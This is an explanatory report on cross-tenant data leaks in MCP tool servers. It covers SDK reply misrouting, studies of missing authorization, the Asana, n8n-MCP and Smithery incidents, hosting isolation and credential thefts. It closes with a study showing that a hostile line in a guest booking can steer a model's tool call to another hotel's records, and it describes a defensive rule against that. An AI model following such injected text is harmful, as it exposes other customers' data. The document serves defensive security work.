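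| An intruder plants a message through a shared queue and a resumed stream | Resumable streams have gone, but a server can still misdeliver change notices to subscribed clients |
| Two of one user's conversations share state by accident | Ends if each conversation creates its own handle |
| The server sends a reply down the wrong connection | Continues, because it never depended on sessions |
| A cache returns another user's result | Continues inside servers, and a wrong label can now cause it at a gateway |

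Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the new TypeScript SDK can answer older clients without sessions. Operators whose older clients need sessions still face the old risks, because they have to run the old code alongside the new. They therefore have to check ownership of session IDs as well as handles.

### Replies on the wrong connection

The best-documented mix-up inside a server is CVE-2026-25536, a flaw in MCP's official TypeScript SDK. GitHub's advisory, *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (4 February 2026), describes two related faults in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3.

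A server built with this SDK has a transport object, which receives requests and returns replies over the network, and a server object, which holds the tools. Some developers created a single transport and used it for everyone, most commonly in servers that ran without sessions. That could misdirect a reply as follows:

1. Clients number their requests so that they can match replies to them. The SDK's client counts up from 0, so Ana's client and Ben's client can easily both be waiting on request 3.
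2. Ana's request 3 asks for her overdue tasks. The transport notes that reply 3 goes to Ana's connection.
3. Ben's request 3 arrives before Ana's reply is ready. The transport overwrites its note, so reply 3 now goes to Ben's connection.
4. The tracker returns Ana's tasks, and the transport sends them to Ben.

This happened without an attack. The server verified both tokens, and the tracker could have applied Ana's permissions correctly to her request. Per-user credentials would not have prevented the mistake, because it happened after the data came back. The fault affected every type of request.

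The other fault arose when developers connected a single server object to several transports. The object kept a reference only to the most recently connected transport. If Ana started a long export and Ben then connected, her progress messages went to Ben's transport. A tool's questions to the user during a call could be misdirected in the same way. Ben would receive them if he had a request in progress with the same number, and otherwise the SDK raised an error. Messages that belonged to no particular request always went to whoever had connected last.

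The advisory is inconsistent about whether this second fault also misdirected final results. Its overview describes them as correctly routed, but its detailed list counts them as affected in most cases. According to the list, a result is misdirected if the request arrives on an older transport after a newer one has connected, which causes the client that made the request to time out. Operators therefore can't safely assume that a shared server object is safe just because its tools only return results.

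Servers that created a new server object and transport for each request or session were not vulnerable, and neither were servers with a single client. Version 1.26.0 fixed the flaw by making reuse of these objects cause an error. The server object now rejects a second connection while the first is open, and a transport without sessions cannot handle more than one request. The update also stops a tool from sending messages after its connection has closed. A faulty server therefore produces errors after the upgrade until its developer creates separate objects. The advisory gave the same change as a workaround for anyone who could not upgrade.

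The flaw also affected other packages. GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions* (2026) reports that versions of `mcp-handler` before 1.1.0 accepted the vulnerable SDK. According to the notice, concurrent requests could share authentication context as well as tool results, so a call might run under the wrong user's identity.

Removing sessions from the protocol doesn't prevent this fault, which was most common in servers without sessions. Requests from different clients can still have the same number, because the current rules only forbid a client from reusing a number while its own earlier request is waiting for a reply. A server can prevent the fault by giving each request its own objects, as Vaswani's migrated server does through the new SDK.

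### Other places where users mix

Opening a database connection takes time, so servers usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them across requests. A connection can retain settings from the last request that used it. Some databases can filter rows by user if the server first records the user's identity on the connection. Suppose the server records Ana, runs her query and returns the connection to the pool. Ben then calls a new tool whose developer forgot to record the user, and his request gets the same connection. The database still filters for Ana, so Ben gets her rows.

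The server can avoid this by recording the user in a setting that expires with the transaction, as PostgreSQL's `SET LOCAL` does. The database rule should also return no rows when it finds no user, so that a missing setting produces an empty result instead of another user's data. Opening a new connection for every request would also remove the leftover setting, but would be slower.

The server's own caches need the same care. MCP's labels don't apply to the results of tool calls, so they would not have stopped Ben from receiving the stored copy of Ana's `my_overdue_tasks` in the earlier case. The server has to include the verified user in the cache key, along with everything else that affects the result. It can share one entry across a tenant only if everyone there may see the same data. Even with a correct key, Ana can still get stored results after her manager removes her from a project,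 unless the server clears them or checks her permissions again.

A subtler mix-up can happen when a server keeps the current caller in one shared variable, a habit left over from single-user servers. The server works on other requests while it waits for the tracker. Suppose Ana's request sets the variable to Ana and waits, and Ben's request then sets it to Ben. When the tracker answers Ana's request, the rest of that request runs as Ben. The developer can prevent this by passing the user's identity along with each request.

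Files can outlast a request in the same way. If `export_attachments` always writes to `/tmp/export.zip` and Ben's export fails before it writes anything, the server may send him the archive that Ana's call left there. Each request needs its own directory, which the server should delete even when the call fails. Giving each user a separate container or machine would keep many of these mistakes from exposing one user's data to another.

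Two conversations belonging to the same user can also get mixed up. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for AI agents, describes how a developer's wrong assumption about sessions can make the conversations share state on one server, so that instructions from one influence the other. An ownership check can't detect this because both conversations belong to the same user.

### A test with two accounts

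An operator can look for most of these faults with two test accounts in different tenants. The operator puts a distinctive phrase in each account's data and connects both accounts through the same AI application, so that they share a client ID. Running a test copy of the server with one process and a very small database connection pool makes the accounts share as much as possible.

The test begins with simultaneous calls:

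1. Both accounts make the same call at the same moment, with the same request number, thousands of times. The calls should include slow tools, tools that report progress and tools that ask the user a question.
2. The tester searches everything each client receives, including progress and error messages, for the other account's phrase. Timeouts also need investigating, because a client gets no reply if the server sent it elsewhere.
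3. The tester repeats the calls one straight after another, to catch caches and pooled connections, and cancels some of them halfway, since developers often forget to clean up after a failed call.

Timing faults can be rare, so a test that finds no leak only limits how common they are. If 10,000 independent pairs of calls show no leak, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At 3 in 10,000, a server that handled a million such pairs a day could still leak 300 times a day.

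The tester then creates some state from each account and confirms that each account's own handle works. Next, using each account's own valid token, the tester sends the other account's handle to every tool that accepts one, including tools that change or delete things. The server should refuse each time, ideally with the same answer it gives for an invented handle. A message such as "this report has expired" is useful to Ana but would reveal to Ben that her report existed, so the server should check ownership before expiry.

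The operator should then check the state from the owner's account, in case the server made the change and then returned an error. The same swap works for request state from a half-finished confirmation, and for session IDs on servers that still accept older clients. Unlike the simultaneous calls, the swap doesn't depend on timing, so one attempt per tool will usually expose a missing check. The operator has to repeat it for each new tool that accepts a handle.

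## How often do tool servers fail to check the caller, and what has leaked?

Operators seldom publish such tests, so most of the public evidence comes from outside researchers. In 2026 they read the source code of thousands of servers and probed thousands of live ones, and found checks missing in a large share of both. These studies did not measure how often a live server gives one customer's records to another, so there is no reliable rate for the failure that exposes Ana's tasks to Ben.

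### What the source code shows

In March 2026 Huang and colleagues published an analysis of 6,137 MCP server projects written in Python or JavaScript and taken from public catalogues. Most are obscure, with 5,246 having 50 or fewer stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like.

The researchers looked for what they call caller identity confusion, in which a server runs a call on authorization that someone else obtained. They describe three patterns:

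- **No authorization.** The server runs any call that reaches it.
- **Authorization once, then reuse.** The server obtains access once, often at start-up, and uses it for every later call. If Ana signs in on Monday and the server keeps her tracker token in memory, Ben's call on Tuesday runs with her token.
- **Authorization bound to the caller.** The server requires a new authorization when a different caller appears. Only this pattern keeps callers apart, and fewer servers follow it.

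Their program, MCPAuthChecker, examines each project in three stages:

1. It finds where each tool starts to run. Developers register tools in many different ways, so the program uses CodeQL, a system for searching source code by its structure, to recognise the common ones.
2. It follows the code from that point to any sensitive operation, such as running a system command, writing a file or sending a network request. Along the way it looks for an authorization check that applies to this particular call.
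3. If the code contains a check but the program can't determine whether it covers every call, it starts the server on the researchers' own machine and calls the tool. A call that succeeds without an authorization failure shows that access already granted is enough.

A server counts as insecure if it lets a call reach a sensitive operation without authorization, or if it caches authorization or reuses it across calls. By that standard, 2,846 servers (46.4%) were insecure.

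In the breakdown, 1,279 servers have no check, 242 authorize once and store the result, and 1,639 check while running but rely on state in memory or on partial checks that may not cover every call. These add up to more than 2,846, so some servers must be in more than one group. The largest group is also the most loosely defined. It could include both a server that runs everyone's calls as Ana and one that lacks the check in a single minor tool.

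The same breakdown lists 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 listed as neither secure nor insecure. If the program could not classify those projects, the insecure share of the rest is 52.7%.

Among projects with more than 1,000 stars, 65% of those classified were insecure, though only 66 were classified. The researchers also examined 87 widely used MCP projects with over 1,000 stars and found that 8 had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The share of popular projects that are insecure is therefore either about two-thirds or about one in eleven, depending on how much harm a fault must allow to be included.

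On projects that the researchers had checked themselves, the program missed authorization in 8% to 10% of cases and had a false positive rate of 4% to 5%. Errors of that size would move the headline figure by some percentage points but would not change the overall conclusion.

### Servers with only one user

The attack that Huang and colleagues consider requires a legitimate user who has already authorized the server and someone else who can send it calls. Many servers have no such second caller. MCPAuthChecker would probably still class the server on Ana's laptop as insecure, because the server reuses one key for every call, even though that key is her own.

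The method can't separate these cases. The researchers ran local and networked servers behind the same proxy, which made them all callable in the same way, and they give no separate figure for servers built to be shared. So 46.4% is the proportion of projects whose code doesn't keep callers apart, not the proportion of shared servers that leak.

On a server with one user, the fault matters only if another program on the same machine can call the server or somebody moves it to a network. One project in the study connects to the workplace chat service Slack, signing in once with a high-privilege token and using it for all later calls. On a laptop, that token serves one person. If a colleague installs the same code on an office machine for everybody, anyone who can reach the server can read and post messages under that account.

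The researchers suggest binding the token, the client ID and the connection to a session that the server creates during the `initialize` exchange. MCP has since removed that exchange, and users of one hosted assistant may share a client ID, so the server has to bind the verified user as well.

### What live servers show

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, published in May 2026 by a team from Fudan University and Central South University, started with 28,715 addresses that showed signs of MCP. The team collected them using FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index machines connected to the internet. They sent each address an `initialize` request and kept the 7,973 live servers that returned a valid MCP reply. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

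Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.0%) relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth sign-in.

The team examined a random selection of the servers without authentication, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a customer-records server that a company had meant for internal use. The company had left out authentication by mistake, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

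The 40.55% is also a share of addresses rather than distinct services. The team removed duplicates by IP address and port, but when they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as redundant, many of them copies of one deployment. The other servers presumably include copies too.

The team tested whether an attacker could subvert the sign-in on the OAuth servers. They connected the assistant in Visual Studio Code to each server, recorded the sign-in traffic, and searched it for nine types of flaw. To find flaws that don't show up in ordinary traffic, they sent altered requests, for example with the PKCE values removed. They checked each of the program's 379 alerts by hand and ruled out 54.

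All 119 servers that they could test had at least one flaw, and the total was 325. The three most common flaws will be familiar from the consent attack:

| Flaw | Servers (of 119) | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register an application with any return address | 114 | An attacker can have a victim's authorization code sent to his own machine |
| Sign-in works without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 | Someone who intercepts a code may be able to exchange it for a token |
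| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 | The user can't see who will receive the result |

Each of these helps a stranger obtain a valid token in Ana's name, but none is a complete attack alone. For example, an attacker who registers his own return address still has to get Ana to open his link and finish the sign-in. The team did not take over any real accounts and tested full attacks only in controlled environments. Their reports to vendors led to nine entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws.

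The finding that every server had a flaw applies only to those 119, which are not a representative sample of the 2,428. The team needed servers where unknown applications could register themselves, and that requirement alone removed more than half. The team also dropped 316 servers because strict company access controls blocked the team, and those servers are probably better guarded than the rest. The study also missed servers behind firewalls or on private networks, because the search engines can't reach them.

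### Why the two sets of figures don't combine

The figures 46.4% and 40.55% look like two estimates of one thing, but they answer different questions about different objects. Huang and colleagues counted code projects and asked whether the code ties authorization to the caller. The May team counted internet addresses and asked whether a server demands any credential. Four imaginary servers show how far the counts can diverge:

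| Server | Huang and colleagues | *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* |
|---|---|---|
| Local server on Ana's laptop that loads her key once | Probably insecure | Not counted, since nobody can reach it from outside |
| Published project that nobody runs | Counted once | Not counted |
| One project running at 50 public addresses | Counted once | Counted up to 50 times |
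| Server that verifies Ben's token on every call but never checks which projects he may read | Could pass as secure | Counted as using OAuth, and none of the nine tests would detect the fault |

Adding the figures would therefore count some servers twice and others not at all, and the size of the overlap is unknown. The 1,279 servers with no check in the code study are the closest match to the 3,233 open addresses, but the two groups aren't equivalent, because an operator may put a server with no checks of its own behind a gateway that requires sign-in. A probe from outside would record that server as authenticated.

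The bottom row of the table shows the most serious gap. In that case Ben's token is genuine, but the server wrongly fetches Harbour with it. To look for this from outside, a researcher needs either accounts at two customers of the same service or a copy of the server with realistic data for two tenants.

### When the check is there and still fails

In work presented in 2026, Akamai researchers used an AI-assisted program to examine how about 300 official MCP servers communicate with the systems behind them. They reported vulnerabilities in three widely used projects, all of which connect models to databases.

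Two of the three lacked authentication. The server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, could accept calls over the network without authenticating them, so anyone able to reach it could query the data. Its maker, StarTree, added OAuth as an option two weeks after Akamai's report, but the weak query check behind it was still in the code. A tool in Alibaba's database server let anonymous callers search descriptions of a database's tables, and Alibaba decided not to change it.

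The server for Apache Doris, another analytics database, verified each user's token, assigned the user a clearance level, and inspected every query before running it. But it added the text of one tool argument to the query without validating it, and the inspection covered only the first part of the combined text. A caller with any clearance level could therefore put database commands into the argument and have the server run them. Akamai reported the flaw on 27 November 2025, and Apache released a patch on 30 December.

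In the project tracker, the equivalent would be a server that checks Ben's token and his membership of Merger, then copies an unchecked "sort by" value from his call into the database query. The membership check is correct, but extra text in that value can still make the query reach Harbour. The server can prevent this by accepting only values from a fixed list and checking the request in the exact form in which it will run. Using a database account limited to Ben's rights would also help, since an injected command could then do no more than Ben could.

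The three projects out of 300 don't imply a 1% failure rate, because Akamai presented them as examples of a wider problem and didn't say how many servers failed. Akamai isn't the only source for the published flaws, since Apache patched one and StarTree responded to another.

### Asana, May and June 2025

The Asana bug was in a live commercial service with many customers. The MCP server was opt-in, and Asana's documentation page for it, *MCP Server*, warned that it was an experimental beta and might produce errors or unexpected results. UpGuard reports that the bug appears to date from the server's initial release, in which case it was live for 34 days before Asana found it on 4 June.

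The data at risk included task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). Asana told customers that the exposure was limited to data an MCP user had permission to access. UpGuard found that Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the server, so the figure of about 1,000 affected customers probably counts those at risk rather than those whose data leaked.

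Asana took the server offline, corrected the code, and restored service on 17 June. It also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand (SANS NewsBites, *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data*, 2025). The public status notices, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the twelve-day outage as maintenance. Customers learned the reason on 16 June, twelve days after the discovery. To investigate, they could ask Asana for logs and a list of their users who had used the server.

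The cause never became public in useful detail. Lyons, reporting for The Register, found no explanation of the coding error in Asana's incident report, and the company offered its formal post-mortem only on request. The error could have been a missing tenant check, a cache that ignored the user, or a reply sent to the wrong client, as in CVE-2026-25536. Other operators therefore couldn't use the incident to check their own code for the same mistake. Asana also did not disclose how many requests, if any, returned another customer's data.

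### n8n-MCP, May 2026

The n8n-MCP flaw is much better documented, because its maintainer published the cause. n8n is a program that automates work by linking applications, for example to copy each new web shop order into a spreadsheet. n8n-MCP is a tool server that AI assistants use to manage these workflows.

n8n-MCP has a multi-tenant mode that lets an operator serve many customers from one copy. In this mode, every request should carry two headers, one with the address of the customer's own n8n installation and one with its key. The server's settings may also hold the address and key of the operator's own installation. According to the maintainer's advisory of 18 May, GitHub's *GHSA-JXX9-PX88-PJ69* (2026), the server silently used the operator's address and key if a request lacked either header.

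A signed-in customer could therefore read and change the operator's workflows, stored data, records of past runs and descriptions of its credentials. If the operator's installation allowed workflow code to reach the operating system, the customer might also have been able to run programs there. The operator's key usually had broad powers, because keys in the free edition of n8n are unrestricted by default. A customer who forgot to fill in one setting could have edited the operator's workflows by accident.

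Version 2.51.2 repaired the flaw. The server now rejects multi-tenant requests that lack either header before any tool runs, and it refuses to connect with the operator's credentials in multi-tenant mode, so a code path that skips the header check will fail too. The update also stopped several diagnostic tools from revealing the operator's address. The maintainer recommended that operators who couldn't upgrade run a separate copy of the server for each customer, which removes the faulty path.

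MITRE's *CVE-2026-45707* (2026) rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10. In an assessment from 1 June included in the record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none". The advisory lists every version before 2.51.2 as affected, but it does not estimate how many operators ran the shared mode or how many requests went through on the wrong key. Each operator would have to check its own logs for such requests.

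The same server had more problems in July. Before version 2.56.1, n8n-MCP did not separate its backup copies of workflows by customer, so one customer could read or delete another's backups, including any authorization headers in them, according to *CVE-2026-54052 Detail* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). GitLab's *CVE-2026-55608* (2026) describes a related flaw, fixed in version 2.57.4, that under some conditions let a customer reach backups stored in a default area that belonged to no particular customer. The May fix was sound, but it covered only the choice of credentials, and the backups were stored separately and needed their own check.

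### Why nobody notices

When the server sends Harbour's overdue tasks to Ben's assistant, it returns a successful response in the right format. The model summarizes the response in a paragraph, which may leave out the project number that would have looked odd. If Ben asked a broad question, such as which tasks are late this week, he may assume that the unfamiliar ones belong to a colleague. Ana sees no sign of the leak, because nobody touched her account or changed her data.

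The logs look normal too. The tool server's log shows Ben's valid token, a tool he may use, and a success code. With a shared credential, the tracker's log shows its usual key. Huang and colleagues note that when servers reuse one authorization, the service behind them receives valid credentials and can't distinguish misuse from ordinary work. In the n8n-MCP case, the operator's installation would have recorded calls made with the operator's own key.

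Asana and CISA had no sign of misuse, but a leak of this kind leaves few signs, so misuse may still have occurred. Public incidents probably understate how often such leaks happen, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

Operators can collect evidence of leaks themselves. If the tracker labels each record with the tenant that owns it, the tool server can compare that label with the caller's tenant just before it replies, and block the reply and raise an alarm if they differ. Logging both values for every call would also let an operator work out later whose data went where. The server has to take the caller's tenant from the verified token and the owner from the stored record, because a label copied from the request would always match. This check wouldn't catch a reply that is misrouted after the check, on its way to the client. To detect that, the operator can leave the distinctive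 phrase from the two-account test in a test customer's live records and watch for it in every other customer's traffic.

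## What must a hosting platform keep separate?

So far, the tracker's maker has run its own tool server, and Ana's safety has depended on that one company. Many operators instead hand their code to a hosting platform, which runs other companies' programs on its machines. The platform's customers are operators, such as the tracker's maker or a payroll company. The engineering firm and the law firm are the tracker's customers, and the platform usually has no record of them.

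The operator now relies on the platform for four more things:

- The build system turns submitted source code into a running program. One operator's build must not reach another operator's files or the platform's own keys.
- The secret store holds the keys and tokens that servers use. It must release the tracker's key only to the tracker's server.
- The network must deliver requests to the right server and prevent neighbouring programs from reading them.
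- Isolation between running programs must stop the payroll server's code from reading the tracker server's memory.

### Four ways to keep programs apart

A platform uses the least computing power when it runs many customers' programs in one shared process. Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites on a worldwide network, does this in its Workers service. V8, the JavaScript engine from Google's Chrome browser, runs each customer's code in an isolate, which stops the code from reading memory outside it. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, giving every customer a separate process could easily multiply processor use by ten. Cloudflare adds further barriers around the shared process, which cannot access the disk or network directly, and it keeps free customers out of the processes that serve its enterprise customers.

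Processors can leak data across this boundary. Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* describes a test on Cloudflare's production network against programs that the researchers controlled. They used Spectre, a class of attacks that infers secrets from traces left when a processor guesses which instructions come next. Their program read a sign-in token from a neighbouring program at up to 12 bits per second, with 99% accuracy. At that speed, reading a 1,000-character token would take about 11 minutes, compared with almost three days for an earlier attack on Workers that ran at 120 bits per hour. Cloudflare has since mitigated the attack, partly with a processor feature that blocks one isolate from reading another's memory, and found no sign of real attacks over the past three years.

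A container gives each program its own process and its own view of files and the network. The operating system's kernel, the core software that controls memory and devices, enforces this separation and stops ordinary code from reading another container's files or memory. But all containers on a machine share the same kernel, so a flaw in it can let an attacker escape one container and reach the others.

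Some platforms put a second kernel, running in user space, between the container and the host's kernel. Google's gVisor, the best-known example, handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker then usually has to exploit a flaw in the user-space kernel before attacking the host's. Programs that read and write many small files tend to run more slowly in this setup.

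A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. Docker runs its agent sandboxes in microVMs, which share no memory or processes with the host. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a microVM's kernel must also break the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, to reach data in neighbouring microVMs. This boundary is still imperfect because, as Cloudflare points out, the Spectre processor flaw has no complete fix wherever two customers' code runs on one physical machine.

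### What AWS and Cloudflare promise

Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts agents and tool servers on Bedrock AgentCore Runtime. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* says each user session gets its own microVM, with separate processing, memory and files. By default, the microVM stops after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, and AWS then clears its memory. If the operator has turned on persistent storage, files can survive and return when the session resumes.

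AWS uses the session ID in a request's header to choose the microVM, but it does not check which user the session belongs to. The operator's software must record which user owns each ID and check it. Without that check, Ben can reach Ana's machine with her session ID, much as in the Python SDK flaw. AWS's sample code builds an ID from a user number and a conversation number, and mentions a random ID as an alternative. If an operator copies the first form and forgets the check, Ben can guess Ana's ID and reach her machine.

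AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* divides the remaining security work between AWS and the operator. AWS secures the hardware, the microVM boundary and the network infrastructure, and patches the operating system's kernel. The operator is responsible for its own code, access policies and network settings, and for defending against prompt injection. It must also take care when identifying users, because AWS can verify a signed token but also accepts a user ID in a header without verifying it. If the operator copies that ID from Ben's request, Ben can submit Ana's ID instead of his own.

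These promises cover AgentCore's microVM option. AWS also offers an option based on larger virtual machines, where several agents can work in one session and share its files. So an operator that relies on "session isolation" to keep two agents apart needs to know which option it has chosen.

Cloudflare sells sandboxes for running unvetted code, such as code written by a model. It separates the sandboxes from each other, but its *Sandbox security* warns that everything inside a sandbox is shared. Processes can read each other's files, even if they run under different Linux user accounts. Users who need protection from each other therefore need separate sandboxes.

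Cloudflare selects the sandbox by name, and the name doesn't identify who sent the request, so the operator must authenticate the caller and derive the name from the verified identity. Cloudflare's how-to guides take the name from the web address, which the company says is only to keep the examples short. If an operator copied that code into a live service, one user could open another's sandbox by editing the address.

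Cloudflare leaves similar work to developers who host MCP servers on Workers, and advises them to store lasting data under the authenticated user. Its `requiredScopes` setting only advertises the expected scopes to clients, so the developer's own code must check that the token contains them. A developer who assumed the setting enforced those scopes could let an assistant with read-only approval edit tasks.

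Anthropic divides responsibility similarly for customers who run their own sandboxes for its Managed Agents service. Under its *Security model*, Anthropic is responsible for isolation between tenants in the parts it runs, while customers must secure the sandbox image and limit the sandbox's network access.

### Separate machines, same records

If the tracker's maker gives every user session its own microVM, Ben's process can no longer read Ana's memory. This removes several of the faults described earlier, but not the ones that don't depend on shared memory.

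| Fault | Effect of a separate machine for each user session |
|---|---|
| A shared variable holds the last caller's identity | Stopped, because each machine has one caller |
| One transport object sends Ana's reply to Ben | Stopped, because Ana and Ben use different objects |
| Ana's export is still in a temporary file | Stopped, unless the operator restores her saved files for Ben |
| An external cache omits the user from its key | Continues, because both machines read the same cache |
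| A tool lacks its membership check and uses a shared credential | Continues, because Ben's machine can request any project |
| Ben presents Ana's session ID or sandbox name | Continues, because the platform sends him to her machine |

When Ben's machine fetches Harbour's tasks because of the missing membership check, no isolation boundary fails. The platform can't tell which projects belong to which firm, so it has no reason to block this traffic.

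This can happen in AgentCore, where any code in a microVM can obtain the credentials of the execution role, the AWS identity under which the program runs. If that role can read the whole tracker database, code in either Ana's or Ben's microVM can reach both firms' projects. The remedy is to use the per-user or per-tenant credentials described earlier and give the role itself very little access.

### The Smithery flaw

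A platform can also lose control of every machine at once without any failure of the isolation between them. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, demonstrated this in June 2025 on Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers that also hosts them. GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes what happened:

1. Developers submitted a server as a code repository. A settings file in the repository named the folder that Smithery's build machine should use as the build's input.
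2. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the repository. The researchers named the folder above it, which turned out to be the home directory of the account that ran the builds.
3. Their build instructions sent them a list of the files there. A second build retrieved a file containing an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's hosted servers.
4. Fly.io uses one type of token both for storing finished programs and for controlling machines. This token had permission to do both. It opened an account with 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own service.
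5. The researchers used the token to run a command with full administrator rights on one of the machines. They then recorded the traffic arriving at a hosted server and found an API key in a client's request.

The same method would have worked on the other servers, so an attacker could have collected credentials from thousands of clients for hundreds of services. An attacker could also have changed the servers' replies to plant instructions for the models that read them.

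GitGuardian found the unchecked folder setting on 10 June and reported the complete attack on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but it doesn't say which records were searched. An attacker could have reached 3,243 applications, though none is known to have lost data this way.

Fly.io runs its customers' containers in hardware-based virtual machines, one of the stronger forms of isolation. That isolation didn't help here because the token worked through the interface that administrators use to control the machines. Checking the folder would have stopped this attack. A token that could only store programs would have limited the damage from this and other build faults, although an attacker might still have been able to replace a stored program. Smithery could also have run each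 build on a disposable machine with no lasting credentials.

### One fault, thousands of credentials

Smithery was a valuable target because so many clients sent it their keys. GitGuardian notes that most MCP servers use long-lived API keys rather than OAuth, so a stolen key may work until someone revokes it. OAuth tokens can grant less access and expire sooner, but they are also dangerous when one company stores them for many others.

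Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, held OAuth tokens that let it read its customers' data in other services. According to the investigation summarised in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. The attacker then searched that data for passwords and for keys to other services, so one theft could lead to more. Salesforce's platform received genuine tokens and returned the data they allowed, so the attack did not depend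 on a flaw in the platform.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, Larsen said in a CyberScoop report, though fewer may have lost data. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Customers who had connected other services with their own API keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

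Similar thefts followed in 2026. In April, an attacker breached the web hosting company Vercel. *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (The Hacker News, 2026) links the breach to OAuth tokens stolen from Context.ai, an AI company. In May, an attacker broke into Composio, which connects AI agents to other applications and holds the credentials for those connections. The attacker started from an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems and then managed to run code in the sandbox where Composio executes tools.

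Composio (2026) lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and about 40 for other applications. It puts the total at 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it had roughly 1.7 million. The attacker probably also reached a cache of 5,241 API keys that customers used to call Composio. The company deleted every such key created before late on 22 May, which broke the service for any customer who had not yet made a new one. Hyperagent, which used Composio, told its users in *Composio Security Incident* that neither company could invalidate the API keys users had supplied for services such as Telegram.

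These cases don't prove that shared hosting is worse on average. Suppose 3,000 operators each run their own server, with a 1% chance per year of losing their credentials. About 30 of them will lose credentials each year on average. If one platform hosts all 3,000 and has the same 1% chance of losing everything, the average is still 30 per year, but all 3,000 lose their credentials at once, about once a century. The platform may have a better security team than most operators, and it can repair every server together, as Smithery did within days. But it also gives attackers a much bigger reward for a single success.

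Operators can limit the damage from a stolen credential by requesting narrow permissions and short lifetimes, and by restricting which network addresses can use it. After the Drift theft, Salesloft published the addresses that Drift's genuine traffic came from. A service that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have refused the attacker's requests from elsewhere. This wouldn't have been enough against an attacker who could run commands on the platform's own machines, as at Smithery, because the requests could then have come from an approved address.

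## Can a correct permission check still release the wrong data when a model makes the request?

Stolen tokens and missing checks are failures of the software around the model, but the wrong data can also be released when that software works as designed. Carla manages three hotels, Alder, Birch and Cedar. They share a reservation system, which treats each hotel as a separate tenant. Her assistant reaches it through a tool called `get_reservations`, which takes a hotel number and the number of bookings to return.

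Carla is working on Alder this morning and asks who is arriving tonight, but the model generates a call with Birch's number. The server verifies her token, finds Birch in her entitlement and returns Birch's arrivals. If she then has the assistant email the list to Alder's front desk, its staff receive the names and phone numbers of another hotel's guests. A membership check would have refused the call when Ben's assistant requested Ana's project by mistake, but it can't help here because Carla is allowed to see Birch.

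### Why the check is enough for an ordinary program

In what Baig and colleagues call parameter-mediated authorization, the caller names a tenant, and the server returns that tenant's rows if the user is entitled to them and refuses otherwise. Most services with many customers work this way. Developers rarely state the assumption behind it, which is that the program's source code determines which tenant a given user's request names, and that an attacker who controls neither that code nor the user's credential can't influence the choice.

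The assumption holds on the reservation system's website. When Carla opens Alder's arrivals page, the page's code puts Alder's number in the request, so the request matches what she wanted. The server only has to confirm that she is allowed to see Alder's arrivals.

With a model, no component does the page's half of the work, because the hotel number is generated text that a stranger's guest note or email can influence. The server can still guarantee that Carla's assistant gets only what Carla may see, but it can no longer guarantee that she asked for it. Baig and colleagues write the set of records that one user's agent can reach as a union:

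*Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every tenant t in E(p)*

Here *p* is the user, *E(p)* is her entitlement, and *Rows(t)* is every record belonging to tenant *t*. The formula includes neither her question nor the hotel she is working on. This makes little difference for a receptionist with one hotel. For a regional manager with 60 hotels, a hostile line in one guest's booking could expose the records of all 60. In the system studied, most users have small entitlements, but operators of hotel portfolios have much larger ones.

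The paper calls a model in this position a stochastic deputy, a variant of the classic confused deputy. By definition, it holds more authority than the current request needs, chooses how to use that authority by a process that can give different results for identical inputs, and receives instructions and data through the same channel.

### The experiment with three hotels

Baig and colleagues tested this situation in a study published in September 2026. In each of 373 trials, a model worked on a hotel task for a user who was entitled to three hotels and was working on one. The tool server held the only database credentials. The researchers compared three designs:

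- In the argument design, the model names a hotel and the server checks it against the user's entitlement. The check is correct and always runs.
- In the no-argument design, the tool has no field for a hotel, and the server takes the working hotel from the session.
- The written-rule design is the argument design plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, whatever any later text says.

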